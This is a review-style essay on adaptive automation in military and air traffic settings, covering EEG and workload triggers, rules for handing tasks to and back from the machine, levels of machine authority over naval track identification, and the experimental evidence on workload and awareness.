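A trigger for overload may have to interpret the same waves in the opposite way from the engagement index. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which theta power rose and alpha power fell as tasks became harder, but more theta lowers the engagement index. To use invented figures, if a surge in workload raises theta from 10 to 16, lowers alpha from 10 to 8 and leaves beta at 8, the index falls from 8 to 6.7, which the NASA loop would treat as a loss of engagement.

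Whether this happens depends partly on where the electrodes are. Aricò and colleagues rely on a rise in theta at the front of the head. The NASA experiments recorded from the centre and back, but D'Alessandro and colleagues calculated the engagement index from the front, where the two interpretations are most likely to conflict.

### A workload trigger for air traffic controllers

Aricò and colleagues built a system that processed raw EEG and changed what an air traffic controller saw in response. They tested it on 12 students who were finishing three years of training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

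Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic to give the system an individual baseline. The software removed the effects of blinking from the EEG, cut the recording into overlapping two-second pieces and discarded those that movement or talking had distorted. From the rest, it extracted two features, theta power at the front of the head and alpha power at the back.

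A classifier then learned which of these features best separated that student's easy traffic from hard traffic, and gave each a weight. During the experiment, the weighted sum became the student's workload score, which the system averaged over 30 seconds. If the average exceeded a threshold, the system switched on its support.

The researchers set each student's threshold to best balance detecting hard traffic against falsely flagging easy traffic. On calibration data not used for training, the classifier was correct 75 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between students, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

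Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the support available and one without. Both scenarios began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The support came on more often in the hard period. When it was available, students responded faster overall, and their EEG workload scores in the hard period were lower. Both differences narrowly reached statistical significance.

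The students rated their workload lower with the support, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). In the paper's discussion, the researchers nevertheless treat the ratings as confirming the EEG result. The EEG result is somewhat circular, because they used the same score to trigger the support and to judge whether it had worked.

The support also left every task to the controller. It hid minor alarms and irrelevant aircraft, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The study had no yoked group, so students may have responded faster because the display was better, regardless of when the support came on. If so, designers could leave the improved display on permanently and do without the EEG cap. The study does show that such a system can run in real time while controllers talk and move about.

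### A controller for lapses of attention

In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) used a similar classifier for the opposite purpose, to reduce automation when the EEG indicated that the controller's vigilance had dropped. They started with a future control room in which the automation does almost everything.

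Fourteen professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport for 45 minutes at a time. Every five minutes, the system selected high or low automation. At the low level, controllers had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. An eye tracker also highlighted any aircraft that the controller had not looked at in the time the aircraft took to fly 1.5 nautical miles, which is about 22 seconds at 250 knots.

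The controllers spent 60 percent of the time in a state that the classifier labeled low vigilance when automation was fixed at the high level, compared with 39 percent with the adaptive system. With the adaptive system, they also looked at new aircraft sooner and moved their eyes between points slightly less often. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret the less frequent eye movements as more careful looking, but they could also mean less monitoring. Rated workload rose from 38 to 43 out of 100, which was not a significant difference, though a rise would be expected when people have more to do.

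The researchers could not measure the controllers' performance because full automation left the controllers too little to do. They acknowledge that they also did not compare their system with random switching, so any occasional return to manual work might have had much the same effect. They trained the classifier to recognise low vigilance using the last five minutes of a dull 15-minute session, assuming that attention had faded by then, but it may have learned to recognise some other effect of sitting still.

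On a warship, a workload trigger like the one in Toulouse would respond when the screen filled with tracks, while the vigilance trigger would be useful in the quiet hours before, when an officer might otherwise stop paying attention. Keeping workload within a band would require both triggers and a reliable way to tell an exhausted officer from a bored one.

### How often a takeover would be justified

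Accuracy figures from experiments can be misleading about how a trigger would perform in service. Hard traffic made up about half of the calibration data, but overload might be rare on a real watch.

Suppose an officer is overloaded 10 percent of the time, and a detector catches 80 percent of overload but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of normal moments. In 1,000 checks, the officer is overloaded in 100, and the detector catches 80 of these. It also raises 90 false alarms in the other 900. It therefore triggers 170 takeovers, and in 90 of them, or 53 percent, the system takes work from an officer who was coping.

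The same detector gives very different results if overload is more or less common:

| Share of time overloaded | Justified takeovers per 1,000 checks | False takeovers per 1,000 checks | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 400 | 50 | 89 percent |
| 10 percent | 80 | 90 | 47 percent |
| 1 percent | 8 | 99 | 7 percent |

A hypothetical detector might catch 75 percent of overloaded moments and give false alarms in 25 percent of normal ones, which is better than the accuracy in Toulouse. If the operator were overloaded 10 percent of the time, the detector would trigger 75 justified takeovers and 225 false ones in every 1,000 moments, so only one takeover in four would be justified.

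Designers can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss more real overload. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to 2 percent and detection to 60 percent, 77 percent of takeovers would be justified, but the officer would get no help in 40 of the 100 overloaded moments. A combined trigger that consults the EEG only when the track count is already high is probably a better remedy. If officers are overloaded half the time when they have more than 30 tracks, 89 percent of the takeovers the original detector triggers above that count would be justified.

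### Delay, effort and differences between people

Averaging a signal over time makes a trigger steadier but slower. If an officer's workload score jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 when an attack began, and the threshold were 0.48, the average in the Toulouse study, a 30-second average would take 14 seconds to cross it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 4.2 kilometres in that time. D'Alessandro and colleagues calculated heart-rate variability over 60 seconds, and Fortune and colleagues held each level of workload for five minutes in one experiment to give physiological signals time to respond. Such delays may be acceptable when workload builds over half an hour, but they are a serious drawback in a sudden attack.

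Effort can also hide the effect of workload on performance. Prinzel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which nine people tracked a target more accurately when control switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60. They also rated the work as harder at 15 seconds, and their brain responses to tones were smaller and later, a sign of higher workload. A performance trigger would have missed this higher workload because their tracking was more accurate. Perhaps the best argument for a physiological trigger is that it could detect the extra effort before performance failed.

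But effort does not always mean that a person needs help, since skilled people work hard during demanding periods and may be right to. Operators can also fall behind without working harder. The Dutch sailors in de Greef and Arciszewski's second experiment seem to have kept their workload comfortable by leaving distant tracks unidentified. If their physiological signals matched their workload ratings, a physiological trigger would have stayed inactive while the unfinished work grew.

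A threshold that suits one person may also be wrong for another. The six pilots in the study by D'Alessandro and colleagues flew a total of about 100 simulated missions, low along a river or through a canyon. The researchers measured how closely each pilot's engagement index matched from one flight to the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The averages were 0.59 for the river route and 0.69 for the canyon, which they call moderate. The pilots' own workload ratings were more consistent, at 0.74 to 0.85. The index's absolute values varied so much between pilots that the researchers recommend building a profile for each one.

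Such a profile may not last. An officer who calibrates the system when rested could produce different signals at the end of an eight-hour watch, and the system might misclassify that difference as a change in workload. Recalibrating would mean putting the officer through easy and hard traffic again.

EEG-based triggers face further problems when they move from a simulator to the field. D'Alessandro and colleagues asked their pilots to speak only when necessary, because talking contaminates EEG, but officers under attack have to talk. EEG software discards the parts of a recording that speech and movement have distorted, so usable data may be scarcest when the crew is busiest.

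Fortune and colleagues report that their speech estimate generalises to new people, and between supervising robots and working alongside them. This is encouraging, but both settings were experiments. The "true" workload values in their training data came from a computer model of the tasks, so the network learned to reproduce the amount of speech the model predicted. A real battle would differ from the model in ways nobody has yet measured.

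### Military cockpits and drones

Military interest in physiological triggers dates back to at least 1985, when Reising, as cited by Prinzel and colleagues, described a future cockpit that would continuously monitor the pilot's workload and reallocate tasks whenever it became too high or too low. The proposal did not specify the workload levels at which the cockpit should act.

Researchers have since shown that they can measure physiological signs of workload in pilots. Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which 15 US Air Force pilots flew refuelling and landing exercises in an advanced simulator, and their alpha waves weakened as workload increased. Three decades later, D'Alessandro and colleagues studied Army pilots flying scouting missions that included the simulated launch of small unmanned systems. EEG and heart signals changed at similar points in the flights for all the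 pilots. But the machine did not take over any tasks in response, and the researchers present the results as evidence that monitoring is feasible.

Some projects have used physiological signals to trigger automation in simulators. Aricò and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Berka and others that used a simulation of Aegis. By their account, Berka's team monitored workload from EEG in real time, used it to trigger changes in the automation and reported lower workload as a result. They class the study as laboratory work, in which the experimenters closely controlled the environment and the difficulty.

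Fortune and colleagues tested their speech method on volunteers who carried out four simulated tasks, including steering an unmanned aircraft and managing its fuel. An earlier version of the method had run in real time as part of an adaptive system.

None of these projects put a physiological trigger into an aircraft, ship or drone station in service. They showed that sensors can follow changes in demand in a simulator and that software can act on the result. They did not establish how many false takeovers a crew would experience in a month of ordinary duty, which a navy would presumably want to know before using EEG readings to trigger a handover of track identification from the operator to the software.

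### Manipulated signals

A trigger that depends on a classifier can also fail because someone has tampered with its input. In studies of brain-computer interfaces, small, carefully chosen changes to an EEG recording have made classifiers give the wrong answer, even when the altered trace looked normal to a person. Researchers have also planted hidden weaknesses in classifiers by altering their training data.

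Most studies of attacks on EEG classifiers concern systems that let people spell words or control devices by thought, and most alter the recording after the electrodes have captured it. They therefore show that EEG classifiers can be fragile, but not that an enemy could manipulate an officer's workload score from another ship. An attacker would usually need access to the equipment, the training data or the connection between them.

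An attacker with that access may have easier methods than imitating a brain wave. The system in Toulouse sent its workload result to the controller's display over a standard network connection, and a forged message there would have the same effect as a forged EEG. Interference could also disable the trigger without producing a false score. If noise distorted every two-second piece of the recording, the software would discard them all and have no current score. Designers would have to decide whether the machine should then keep the tasks it had, hand them back or take more.

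An enemy without access to the equipment could still influence the trigger by giving the officer more to deal with. Protecting the EEG signal would not prevent this, because the signal would be genuine and the classifier might be correct that the officer was overloaded.

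## What is taken over, when it is returned and who decides

A trigger may correctly detect that an officer is overloaded, but designers still have to choose which work the machine takes, how much authority it has, and when the work returns to the officer. For example, a machine could take 14 tracks and only suggest labels for them, or take a single track and fire at it.

### Whole tasks, parts of tasks and particular tracks

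In the simplest kind of takeover, the machine takes over a whole task. On the ship, it would identify every track, and the officer would keep threat assessment and weapons. Inagaki calls this trading control, because either the person or the computer is responsible for the function at any one time. This makes it clear who is doing the work, but the machine has to be able to identify even the hardest tracks without the officer's help.

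The machine can also take over part of a task. *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* (Rusnock, 2013) describes a framework by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The framework favours automating the first and last stages more than the middle two. In a weapons task, however, acting means firing, which nobody can undo, so the case for automating routine actions does not easily apply.

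Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared partial and full takeover of a weapons task. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a marked path, correct abnormal lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. The computer helped only with the targets, on a fixed schedule, regardless of the pilot's workload. In the partial condition, it identified each target and chose a weapon, and the pilot checked its work and fired. In the full condition, it also fired, and the pilots had to report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

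The pilots followed the path more accurately with partial automation than with none, and most accurately with full automation. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 seconds with full automation. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapons release. The performance results support this only weakly, because pilots flew more accurately with full automation and, as he accepts, there is no easy way to weigh accuracy against response time. He had also expected full automation to strain pilots more, because it left them responsible for a weapon they did not control, but their workload ratings did not differ.

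How well a partial takeover works may depend on its trigger. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared complete and partial reallocation, each triggered by either performance or heart rate. Partial reallocation triggered by heart rate led to about 114 percent more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another.

De Greef and Arciszewski divide the work by track. An officer identifies tracks one at a time, so the system can leave 20 with the officer and give 14 to the machine. They found this division easy to formalise and easy for naval users to understand. It also lets the system adjust the officer's load in small steps.

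They want the machine to take over the work that the officer can give up with the least harm to situation awareness, which would probably be the work involving airliners that keep to their lanes. Rusnock cites Steinhauser, Pavlas and Hancock, who would instead automate the tasks most at risk of failure.

Moving only the easy tracks may not relieve the officer enough. Suppose again that in every five minutes, 16 hostile tracks take 24 seconds each and the other 18 take 12. These times and the 10 seconds of preparation in the last row are invented.

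| What the machine takes | Officer's work per 5 minutes | Share of officer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 seconds | 200 percent |
| The 18 easier tracks | 384 seconds | 128 percent |
| The 18 easier tracks and 6 hostile ones | 240 seconds | 80 percent |
| The 18 easier tracks and 10 seconds of preparation on each hostile one | 224 seconds | 75 percent |

The 16 hostile tracks alone give the officer 384 seconds of work to do in 300. The machine must either take over six of them or do some of the preparation for all 16, such as collecting flight data. If it does the preparation, the officer can still judge every hostile track.

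The system has to identify the easy tracks before it can take them over. Inagaki places automation that separates critical from noncritical work at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because operators usually have no part in that decision. Even a takeover limited to harmless tracks therefore relies on the machine's classification of them as harmless.

### Global and local aiding

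De Greef and Arciszewski use the term "global aiding" for automation that takes over part of the officer's work to relieve a general overload and returns it when things become quieter. Their "local aiding" is a safety net based on critical events. It deals with one track that needs attention soon and is not getting it.

When an officer has 34 tracks to monitor, global aiding might take over the airliners. An officer with only nine might be absorbed in one suspicious ship and overlook an aircraft about to cross the identification safety range. Local aiding would deal with that aircraft and leave the other eight tracks to the officer. A workload trigger would probably not respond, because the officer is not overloaded. De Greef and Arciszewski write that perfect global aiding would make local aiding unnecessary, because the officer would always have attention to spare. They keep local aiding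 because people become distracted or fixate on one problem, and systems do not always detect things in time.

An officer may also have put off a decision on purpose, for example by holding fire on an approaching aircraft while waiting for an answer from the coastguard. A rule based on distance cannot distinguish this officer from one who has forgotten the aircraft. The machine does little harm if it responds by sounding an alarm or suggesting an identity, but if it fires, it overrides a deliberate decision to wait. A local rule therefore needs its own limit on the machine's authority, however urgent the case.

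### One track at four levels of authority

De Greef and Arciszewski name their four levels of automation ADVICE, CONSENT, VETO and SYSTEM. Suppose the radar detects an aircraft at low altitude, outside the air lanes. The officer has not looked at it, so it has the label "pending". The machine assesses it as suspect.

At ADVICE, the officer sees a pending track and can display the machine's assessment with a key press or mouse click. The machine changes nothing itself, so the officer has no action to stop. During a surge, the officer may never ask for the assessment, in which case the aircraft stays pending.

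At CONSENT, the machine signals that its assessment differs from the officer's, but the label still does not change until the officer changes it. The name is misleading because the machine does not request permission to act. Rusnock, summarising a related paper by Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, equates Consent with level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. In that version, the machine would apply the "suspect" label if the officer approved it. In both versions, the label stays as it was if the officer does not respond.

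At VETO, the machine acts on its own assessment and alerts the officer, who can then intervene. It classifies the aircraft as suspect unless the officer objects. De Greef and Arciszewski do not specify a waiting period before the machine acts, and Rusnock equates Veto with level 7, at which the computer acts first and then informs the human. Level 6 fits the usual meaning of "veto" better, because the human can stop the action before it happens.

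At SYSTEM, the machine has the same authority but does not alert the officer, who would have to notice the new label before objecting to it.

The officer gains information and keeps control when the system moves from ADVICE to CONSENT. Under VETO, unlike CONSENT, the machine's assessment stands if the officer is too busy to respond. The officer can correct a wrong label a minute later, provided nobody has acted on it. But if the task is engagement, a VETO alert might arrive after the missile has left the ship, and the officer could stop the attack only if the missile could be aborted in flight.

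A crew could give the machine VETO authority over identification and keep engagement at ADVICE. The officer would then make every decision to fire, but might rely on a label that no person had checked.

Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, in which he and his colleagues compared automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the lowest workload. If designers judge a takeover only by how much work it removes, they will tend to favour levels at which people check less.

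### When the work goes back

Rusnock calls the rule that starts a takeover an invoking strategy and the rule that ends it a revoking strategy. Most of the researchers she reviewed used the same criterion for both, while others left the automation on until the task ended or relied on the user to turn it off. She expects the operator to be stressed and perform worse if the work is returned too soon, and to be bored and less aware if it is returned too late.

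A single threshold can make control switch back and forth. Suppose the system measures task load once a minute, as the percentage of the officer's time it would take to handle every track. The table shows whether the officer or the system has the transferable tracks after each reading.

| Reading | One threshold at 80 percent | On at 80 percent, off at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 76 percent | Officer | Officer |
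| 82 percent | Machine | Machine |
| 78 percent | Officer | Machine |
| 81 percent | Machine | Machine |
| 74 percent | Officer | Machine |
| 58 percent | Officer | Officer |

With one threshold, control of the tracks switches between the operator and the automation four times, although the load barely changes for most of the period. Separate thresholds reduce this to two. Rusnock describes an experiment in which Clamann, Wright and Kaber applied separate thresholds to performance. The automation turned on when performance fell more than one standard deviation below a set average, and turned off when it rose more than one standard deviation above that average.

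Accounts differ on how much harm rapid switching does. Inagaki cites an experiment in which control changed every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. But in a similar experiment that Prinzel and colleagues described, tracking was most accurate at 15 seconds.

Separate thresholds for takeover and return can keep tasks automated longer than necessary when the load settles between them. If the load stayed at 70 percent for two hours, the machine would keep the tracks the whole time, even though 70 percent is too low to trigger a takeover. The officer could gradually lose awareness of the situation despite having enough time to do the work. Bringing the thresholds closer together would reduce this problem but allow more switching.

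A minimum holding time can achieve a similar result with one threshold. If the machine must keep the tracks for at least three minutes, it takes them at 82 percent, keeps them through the readings of 78 and 81, and returns them at 74. There are again two switches, but the handback comes a minute earlier than with separate thresholds. If the load rose to 82 percent a minute later, however, the machine would take the tracks again. Designers can instead require the load to stay below the threshold for some time before a handback. Rusnock also considers measuring less often, which reduces switching but makes the system less responsive. No holding time should prevent an officer from taking back a track that the machine has mislabelled.

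Rusnock compared strategies for turning automation off, using a computer simulation of an operator interpreting reports from several unmanned vehicles. Keeping the automation on for a set duration reduced workload more, while turning it off when workload fell below a threshold maintained situation awareness better. These results depend on how well her model represents real operators.

The system also has to include the tasks it has taken over when it measures demand. Suppose that at 82 percent the machine takes tracks that account for 30 percentage points of the load. The officer's remaining work is 52 percent, which is below the off threshold of 60. If the system used that figure, it would return the tracks at the next reading, the officer's load would go back to 82 percent, and the machine would take them again. This cycle would repeat even if no aircraft arrived or left.

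To avoid this, the system should calculate the load as if the officer still handled every track, as De Greef and Arciszewski's estimate does by using all the tracks present. Heart rate, EEG and reply times cannot provide this figure because they reflect how the officer is doing with the machine's help. They may be useful for starting a takeover, but a fall in these signals could mean either that the surge is over or that the takeover is working.

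Returning tracks can itself overload the officer. Suppose the officer's load has fallen to 58 percent and the machine holds seven tracks. If the officer needs 20 seconds to catch up on each one, returning all seven at once adds 140 seconds of work, or 47 percent of a five-minute period, which brings the total load to 105 percent. If the machine returned two tracks every five minutes, the added work would be 13 percent and the total would be 71 percent.

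*Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) presents a model for one person working with one robot. The model includes both the person's cognitive load and the coordination costs of changing the division of tasks, so a small reduction in load might not justify a change. An adaptive system may also take some time to find a stable division. In a second experiment, Lagu found no strong evidence that the level of automation stabilised within 30 minutes, which is longer than many attacks would last.

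### Who should decide

The case for letting the system decide rests on Rouse's point that overloaded people have little attention left for managing an aid. Fatigue strengthens this case, because tired people in an experiment Inagaki cites were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to use it.

However, operators sometimes choose not to use automation. Rusnock cites a study in which a quarter of operators never turned it on despite high workload, mainly because they wanted to keep control and did not trust it. An automatic trigger would have turned it on anyway, even for any operators who had good reason to distrust it.

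One argument for leaving the decision to the operator is that the operator is responsible for the outcome. Under the principle of human-centred automation, which Inagaki attributes to Billings and Woods, the human must remain the final authority, and only the human may decide when to change the division of functions. A navy that holds an officer accountable for what the ship fires at has a reason to let that officer decide when to give up part of the work. Inagaki also argues that computers fail because of faulty hardware, software or data, so if the computer can start a takeover, the officer may have to watch for mistaken ones. That would add to the workload that the takeover was supposed to reduce.

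Operators can also predict a change more easily if they make it themselves. Inagaki gives the example of a car whose cruise control follows the vehicle ahead. When another car cuts in, the driver may assume the system has detected it and will brake. If the system is still following the original vehicle, the cars may collide.

An officer who sees the screen filling up may likewise assume that the machine has taken over identifying the distant aircraft, and stop doing it. If the load reading is 79 percent and the threshold for takeover is 80, nobody is identifying those aircraft. A clear display of whether the officer or the machine is handling each track would help, but only if the officer looks at it. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming with technology*, warns that opaque or badly timed switching can erode trust and narrow people's attention.

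A supervisor could make the decision instead. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this more feasible than relying on the overloaded operator, but they expect the supervisor would also need independent measurements of workload. On a small ship during a large attack, the supervisor may be just as busy as the operator.

### Authority when there are only seconds to act

Inagaki argues that general principles cannot settle the dispute, and he mathematically analysed one case, in which an engine fails as an airliner accelerates along the runway. The pilot should abort the takeoff if the airliner is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to act.

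His model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate because they cannot tell whether the alert is correct. It also assigns losses to wrong and late decisions, and these losses vary with the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss after an alert under different allocations of authority.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose 10 percent of alerts are false and the computer aborts after every alert. The pilot recognises false alerts but hesitates 20 percent of the time, and otherwise decides correctly. The computer should have authority when

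probability of hesitation × cost of delay > probability of a false alert × cost of a needless abort

In this example, the pilot has a 0.2 probability of delay and the computer has a 0.1 probability of a needless abort. At low speed, if a delay means a loss of 2 units and a needless abort a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.4 (0.2 × 2) for the pilot and 1 (0.1 × 10) for the computer, so the pilot should decide. Close to V1, if a delay means a loss of 50 units and a needless abort a loss of 20, the expected loss is 10 for the pilot and 2 for the computer, so the computer should decide.

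Inagaki's fuller model led to a similar division. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

He also considered how to keep the pilot in authority throughout. The display would have to show "Go" or "Abort", because the pilot would have to interpret "Engine failure", which means different things before and after V1. In later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when the pilot and computer traded authority.

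Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, state that whether the human must have final authority depends on the context. The takeoff analysis supports them, at least where designers can estimate the consequences of a wrong decision and of a late one.

As on the runway, time is short on a warship, where an officer may have two minutes to judge one aircraft and 20 seconds to judge a missile. An airline can estimate from years of service how often an engine sensor gives false alerts, but a navy cannot rely on past rates in the same way because an enemy can deliberately make false identifications more common during an attack.

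### Prompts, agreements and overrides

In some schemes, the machine takes over only if the operator does not act first. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is imminent. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up aggressively, but takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre if the pilot does not respond. This works well partly because a pilot rarely has a good reason to continue towards the ground, whereas an officer can have good reasons not to fire.

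Other schemes make it harder for operators to neglect changing the level of automation. Rusnock describes a study by Sauer and colleagues that included prompted choice, in which the system periodically reminds operators that they can change the level, and forced choice, in which it requires them to move the level up or down. Operators choose the direction of the change in both schemes, but each prompt adds to the demands on someone who may have 34 tracks to watch.

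People can also set limits before workload surges. Rusnock describes "working agreements" that set the lowest and highest level of automation for each kind of task. For example, routine categorisation might range from level 3 to level 7, while firing a weapon could never go above level 4, at which the computer only suggests an action. The system can then change levels quickly within limits the crew chose when they had time to think. However, an agreement depends on how accurate the crew's expectations were, and it may suit one attack but not another.

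In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, propose an automation design for naval surveillance with uncrewed boats. The automation would gather and interpret most of the information, but operators could inspect the unfiltered data. Routine manoeuvres would go ahead automatically, and operators could override them afterwards where physically possible. Safety-critical or escalatory actions would require human approval, and crews could lock critical tasks into that mode before a mission.

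However, "human-approved" actions in this design also go ahead when a visible countdown expires. Suppose five proposals appear at once, each with a 20-second countdown, and an officer needs 12 seconds to check one. The officer can check only one in time, and the other four go ahead unchecked unless the officer stops them. Locking the crew out of automatic mode would not help, because the countdown is part of the approval mode. The design is still a concept. Two naval experts evaluated the initial versions and two more evaluated the mixed design, which is too few to show how crews would use it under attack.

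An override also has to cancel the action the machine is carrying out. In Inagaki's account of the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, the pilot accidentally put the autopilot into a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing. The pilot knew which mode it was in and pushed the aircraft down to land, but did not follow the right procedure to cancel the mode. The autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb, and the pilot pushed harder. On the warship, an officer might change a track's label from hostile to neutral while a separate engagement process continued to act on the old label. For the override to work, changing the label would also have to stop the engagement and prevent the machine from restoring its own label at the next update.

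## What experiments show about workload, performance and awareness

An experiment on adaptive automation needs to compare it with both no automation and static automation, in which the aid works the same way regardless of how the operator is doing. If people do better with an adaptive aid than with no aid, the reason may be that any help is useful. Researchers need the comparison with static automation to show that the timing of the help matters.

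O'Hara and Higgins found that several of the studies they reviewed lacked a comparison with static automation. For example, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) used a driving simulator to test three kinds of help for drivers about to steer into a passing car. The most effective kind overrode the driver and steered the car to safety. But no group drove with a static version, so any automation could have produced the same benefit.

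### One operator and two uninhabited vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) made both comparisons in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Each of the 16 participants, aged 18 to 28, supervised a simulated aircraft and a simulated ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions.

Each participant had four jobs. The aircraft found 20 possible targets per mission, and the participant had six seconds to open a close-up of each one and mark it as enemy or unknown. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, and the participant had to check its camera view and then send the vehicle on or reroute it. Twenty call signs came over the radio, and the participant had to acknowledge only their own. The participant also had to watch a map of the targets identified so far. Eight times per mission, one of the targets jumped two grid squares, and the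 participant had to press the space bar when they noticed. The researchers used this last task, which they call change detection, to measure awareness and to trigger the automation.

The automation took over only target identification. In the static condition, a target recognition system started finding and identifying the aircraft's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the system turned on at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four jumps. In both conditions, once the system was on, it stayed on until the mission ended, so the experiment did not test returning the task to the participant. Each participant completed 12 missions, half of them with a harder version of the radio task.

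| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed, second half of mission | 22.6 percent | 42.9 percent | 57.8 percent |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7 percent | 58.2 percent | 65.6 percent |
| Rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one between static and adaptive automation on the awareness questions. Participants also acknowledged more call signs with adaptive automation than with static, and responded faster, averaging 1.27 seconds compared with 1.48. Their handling of the ground vehicle did not change. The paper gives the adaptive system's advantage over static automation in change detection as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another. The averages differ by 15 percentage points, or about 35 percent.

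The comparison with manual work is convincing. When the machine identified the targets, people had more attention for the map and noticed at least about twice as many changes. On our warship, an officer who no longer had to identify distant airliners might notice that a nearby track had turned.

Adaptive automation's advantage over static automation is much harder to explain, because the two conditions were almost identical. When the radio task was hard, every participant fell below the threshold, so the adaptive system came on for everyone. It stayed off for three participants in their first mission with the easy radio task and for one in the second. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people received the same help at the same time and for the same duration as in the static condition.

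The four missions without help cannot account for the difference. If participants had noticed every change in those missions and 42.9 percent of changes in the other 60, as they did with static automation, the adaptive average would have been only 46.5 percent, not 57.8. Something other than when the trigger turned on the automation must have produced most of the gain, and Parasuraman and colleagues do not identify it. The study therefore supports automating target identification but is weak evidence for doing so adaptively, although the paper presents the advantage over static automation as its most important finding.

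The trigger was also imprecise. A person who notices half of all jumps on average would, by chance, notice fewer than two of the first four in 31 percent of missions, and the system would then treat that person as needing help.

The awareness scores may partly reflect whether participants had time to reply. The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether there were enemy troops in a given sector, so guessing would give about 50 percent. Participants working manually scored 29.7 percent, which suggests that they left many questions unanswered. In a baseline experiment with the same simulation, another group of 16 answered 67 percent correctly over whole missions without any automation.

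### Sailors, air traffic controllers and students

The Dutch naval experiment compared adaptive and non-adaptive runs with four warfare officers and four assistants. De Greef and Arciszewski used the non-adaptive runs to examine their trigger, and de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx published the comparison in 2010. The sailors performed better in the adaptive runs, but their ratings of workload and of trust in the automation did not differ.

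This result matters because the participants were experienced and the workstation was realistic. The lack of a difference in workload is less informative, because with eight people only a large difference would be likely to show, and the same sailors had also given similar ratings to scenarios that differed in difficulty. Unless the machine did the same share of the work in both kinds of run, the better performance could have come from more help rather than well-timed help.

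Hilburn, Jorna and colleagues (1997) tested an aid that advised air traffic controllers on how aircraft should descend. The controllers worked without it, with it always on, or with it on only when traffic was heavy. Judging by pupil size and heart-rate variability, workload was better controlled when the aid appeared only in heavy traffic. The aid was triggered by task load, which the experimenters set, so the study provides little evidence about how well a system could recognise an overloaded controller. The results suggest that constant help can be worse than help confined to busy periods, perhaps because controllers spend effort reading advice even when they don't need it.

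Most other studies that compared adaptive with static automation used students who supervised simulated vehicles. In a 2012 study by Calhoun and others, automation increased when the participant's performance fell and decreased when it improved. O'Hara and Higgins report that participants worked faster and more accurately than with static automation. Participants also rated their awareness higher and their workload lower, but these differences were not statistically significant.

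Studies that used task load as the trigger gave less consistent results. Cosenzo and others (2010) had students look for threats and for changes on a map while the number of targets rose or fell. When the number rose, threat detection declined less with adaptive automation than with static automation, but it declined just as little with no automation. Change detection and rated workload did not differ among the three conditions.

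Reinerman-Jones and others (2011) followed this up and found that a high level of automation helped whether the task load was high or low. Switching between levels made performance worse when the load was high, which they attributed to the distraction of the change. This is a problem for any system designed to switch when workload surges. A fixed high level would have avoided the distraction but brought back the out-of-the-loop problem.

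In a 2011 study by de Visser and Parasuraman, automation that turned on only when participants had more vehicles to control did not improve their target detection. However, participants reported lower workload and greater trust than with static automation, and they had better situation awareness.

The results may be inconsistent partly because the automation does different things in different studies. Taylor and others (2013) had students drive a simulated ground vehicle while watching for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive help worked better than static help when it relieved the mental demand that was overloading the student. When it relieved a different demand, it helped much less and sometimes increased workload. In an air traffic simulation by Kaber and others (2005), adaptive automation helped more with gathering information and carrying out actions than with analysing information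 and making decisions. If this also holds in a naval command centre, an officer would benefit more from automation that collects a track's flight history than from automation that decides whether the track is hostile.

After reviewing this literature, O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that the research cannot explain. They also conclude that it is likely to lower workload compared with manual work but raise it compared with static automation, because people have to keep track of changes in the automation.

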